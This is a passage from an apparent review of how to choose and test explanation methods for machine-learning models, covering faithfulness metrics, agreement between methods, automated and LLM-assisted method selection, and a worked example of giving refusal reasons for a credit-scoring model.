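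Researchers have therefore begun to test the measures themselves. Saifullah and colleagues rejected two of their measures, monotonicity and infidelity. Monotonicity gives only a yes or no, and a little noise turned almost every answer into a no. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention. This result applies to a version of infidelity that adds noise to the input, so it does not discredit the version that Decker and colleagues used, which blurs areas of the image.

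A more general test, which Chan and colleagues call diagnosticity, checks how well a measure separates real explanations from random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best on this test, which is a reason to prefer them to measures that fail it. But passing is only a minimum requirement, and the credit example shows that even these two measures can rank two sensible explanations differently.

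Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is one requirement with several details left open. Measuring it requires deciding how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. The setting can justify some of these decisions. For example, sufficiency is the right test if the claim is that a defendant's age was enough for a high-risk rating, while comprehensiveness is the right test if the claim is that the rating would have been lower without the age. Matching the test to the claim is more useful than averaging the two measures, but it requires a precisely stated claim.

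### Using agreement as a filter

Zhou and colleagues, whose genomics benchmark found little agreement between methods, propose guidelines in three tiers of increasing effort. The first tier, which every study should meet, requires using at least three methods of different kinds (such as gradient-based, perturbation-based and attention-based), measuring their agreement, and comparing them with random explanations. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random, researchers should stop, because the explanations are probably unreliable.

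The second tier adds tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, again comparing the explanations with random choices. It also checks whether explanations get worse under particular conditions, such as when the model's confidence is low. The third tier is laboratory work. This order saves money because a project that fails the cheap tests can be stopped before the expensive ones begin.

The comparison with random explanations is the strongest part of the first tier, because it shows whether an explanation carries any information. The rule about stopping when methods disagree is weaker, because methods of different kinds may measure different quantities. The rule could therefore halt work on a model as simple as 2a + b even when no method is wrong. It would also have halted most of the researchers' own benchmark, even though all five methods did reasonably well at finding CTCF binding sites.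 The guidelines set no threshold for strong disagreement, so each team would have to choose one. A better rule would require stopping only when methods that estimate the same quantity disagree, and investigating other conflicts.

Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability in AI-Based Applications*, use agreement between methods to shorten the list of candidates. They applied six methods to an image classifier, reduced each explanation to the region it highlighted and measured how much the regions overlapped. Overlap was generally low, but LIME resembled Kernel SHAP, and Integrated Gradients resembled Gradient SHAP. They recommend dropping one method from each such pair and keeping at least one gradient-based, one perturbation-based and one attention-based method.

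Removing near-duplicate methods is sensible, but the measured overlap needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Kernel SHAP highlighted 61% of the area that LIME did, which is what chance alone would produce if Kernel SHAP highlighted 61% of the whole image.

Grobrügge and colleagues also suggest that low agreement between different kinds of methods can increase confidence that the highlighted features matter. But when methods estimate the same thing, low agreement should reduce that confidence, as the earlier calculation with invented error rates showed.

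### Choosing by explicit argument

A team can also write down its reasons for and against each method and have a program work out which reasons prevail. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose model valued a customer's house lower than the customer expected. The agency can explain the valuation with LIME or with a counterfactual, such as what the price would be if the house had another balcony.

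The agency's rules favour short explanations and trustworthy methods, and oppose methods that need a lot of computation. The agency ranks trustworthiness first, then low computation, then brevity. It also knows that someone can manipulate LIME to hide a model's biases. The program treats each rule as an argument that may attack others, and accepts the arguments that survive these attacks. Methnani and colleagues conclude that the agency should use the counterfactual explanation.

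The printed rules support the opposite choice. They count only against costly methods, and the listed facts describe LIME as cheap, so nothing rules it out. The counterfactual method is costly, and only its trustworthiness could outweigh this. The rules infer trustworthiness from stability, but no listed fact establishes that the counterfactual method is stable. To reach the intended conclusion, the agency would need to add that fact and a rule against untrustworthy methods.

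This mistake also shows an advantage of the approach, because anyone can find it by reading the rules, whereas a team that chose the counterfactual by intuition would have left nothing to check. But the rules' results still depend on the facts people enter and how they rank their preferences. Methnani and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users.

### Automated selection

As Methnani and colleagues describe it, Cugny and colleagues' AutoXAI automates the search for an explanation method. The user describes the situation, one component selects the methods that fit it, and another searches their settings for the best combined score on a set of measures. This saves work, but the search optimises whatever measures and weights the user gives it. A search over many settings also tends to find some that scored well by luck, so the team should confirm the winner's score on new cases.

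In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) start with the user's question instead. They argue that people express their uncertainty in ordinary language, while most tools require them to pick a technique. Only some techniques can answer a given question, and many users can't tell which. In their medical imaging example, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) classifies the question and passes it to one of four explanation techniques. Users who know what they want can still pick a technique themselves.

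Vlases and Morrison assume that people choose badly without the system, but they have tested neither this assumption nor whether the system helps. They suggest comparing users who have the system with users who see the same techniques without it.

Similar systems add safeguards. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) lists the functions the language model is about to run, so the user can check how it understood the question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) gives the language model a description of each method. If the current explanation can't answer the user's question, the system tells the user in plain language and runs another method that can. In both systems, ordinary software computes the explanations, so the language model doesn't invent the scores, though it can still choose the wrong method.

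Matching the user's question to a method works well for choosing between a counterfactual and an attribution. It doesn't help with choosing between SHAP and LIME, which answer similar questions, or show that either is faithful. A wrong match may also be hard to notice. A refused applicant who asks "Why me?" could want the reasons for the decision, a way to change it or evidence of discrimination, and an answer to one of these questions would look reasonable even to an applicant who meant another. When the question is ambiguous, the system should ask what the user wants to do with the explanation.

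### A worked choice for a credit model

Suppose a US lender uses gradient-boosted trees to score loan applications, refuses anyone who scores below 600, and has found no interpretable model that predicts as well. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

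The lender first states a precise question: which features account for the gap between this applicant's score and that of a typical approved applicant? This question concerns contributions to a single decision and specifies the baseline, so the lender can rule out most methods before testing any.

| Method | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Exclude | Tree ensembles have no useful derivatives |
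| Permutation importance | Exclude | It shows what the model's accuracy depends on, not why one person was refused |
| Surrogate rules | Exclude | They may contradict the model about this applicant |
| LIME | Exclude | Its scores depend on random samples and a chosen neighbourhood, and an exact method is available |
| TreeSHAP | Use for the reasons | It divides exactly this gap among the features |
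| Occlusion | Use as a check | It treats interactions differently |
| Counterfactual | Use for advice | It shows what would change the decision |

The lender uses marginal masking, because conditional masking could attribute a refusal to a feature that the model never used. Suppose the typical approved applicant scores 640 and the refused applicant 560. TreeSHAP divides the difference of −80 into −35 for missed payments, −30 for debt, −20 for income and +5 for a long credit history.

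The baseline affects which reasons appear. If the lender compared the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the applicant's debt equalled that average, debt would score zero and drop off the list. Comparing with approved applicants suits someone who wants to know why others succeeded. Shanklin and colleagues examine a similar procedure from a US bank, which ranks possible lists of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open, so the lender should record why it chose this baseline.

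The lender can then decide how many reasons to give by running the model on altered applications. If the features act separately, giving the typical approved applicant this person's missed payments lowers the score to 605, which is still a pass. Adding this person's debt lowers it to 575, which is a refusal. Missed payments alone therefore don't account for the refusal, but the two reasons together do. Replacing both of the refused applicant's values with those of the typical approved applicant raises the score from 560 to 625. The two reasons therefore pass both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. In a real tree ensemble, interactions would change these figures, so the lender should run the model and not just add up the features' scores.

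Before using the procedure, the lender tests it on past refusals that played no part in designing it. It sets the pass mark in advance, for example that the listed reasons must pass both tests in 95% of cases, and compares the result with randomly chosen reasons. It also makes three further checks:

- If occlusion gives a feature a very different score from TreeSHAP, the feature probably acts jointly with another, and the notice should mention both.
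- If two reasons swap places when income changes by a trivial amount, the lender treats them as tied.
- Layer-by-layer randomisation doesn't apply to trees, but the lender can retrain the model on shuffled outcomes and confirm that the explanations change.

The lender sets one method, baseline and pass mark for all applicants, so nobody can choose a convenient explanation for a particular case. Its records include the model version, every method it tried and how often the reasons failed the tests. When the reasons fail for a new applicant, a staff member examines the case before the lender sends the notice.

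The applicant can't work out what to do next from the list of reasons, since nobody can undo a missed payment. To find what would help, the lender searches for changes the applicant could realistically make and checks each by running the model. If reducing debt by £4,000 would raise the score to 603, the lender can say so under a separate heading in the notice, with a warning that it may have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.
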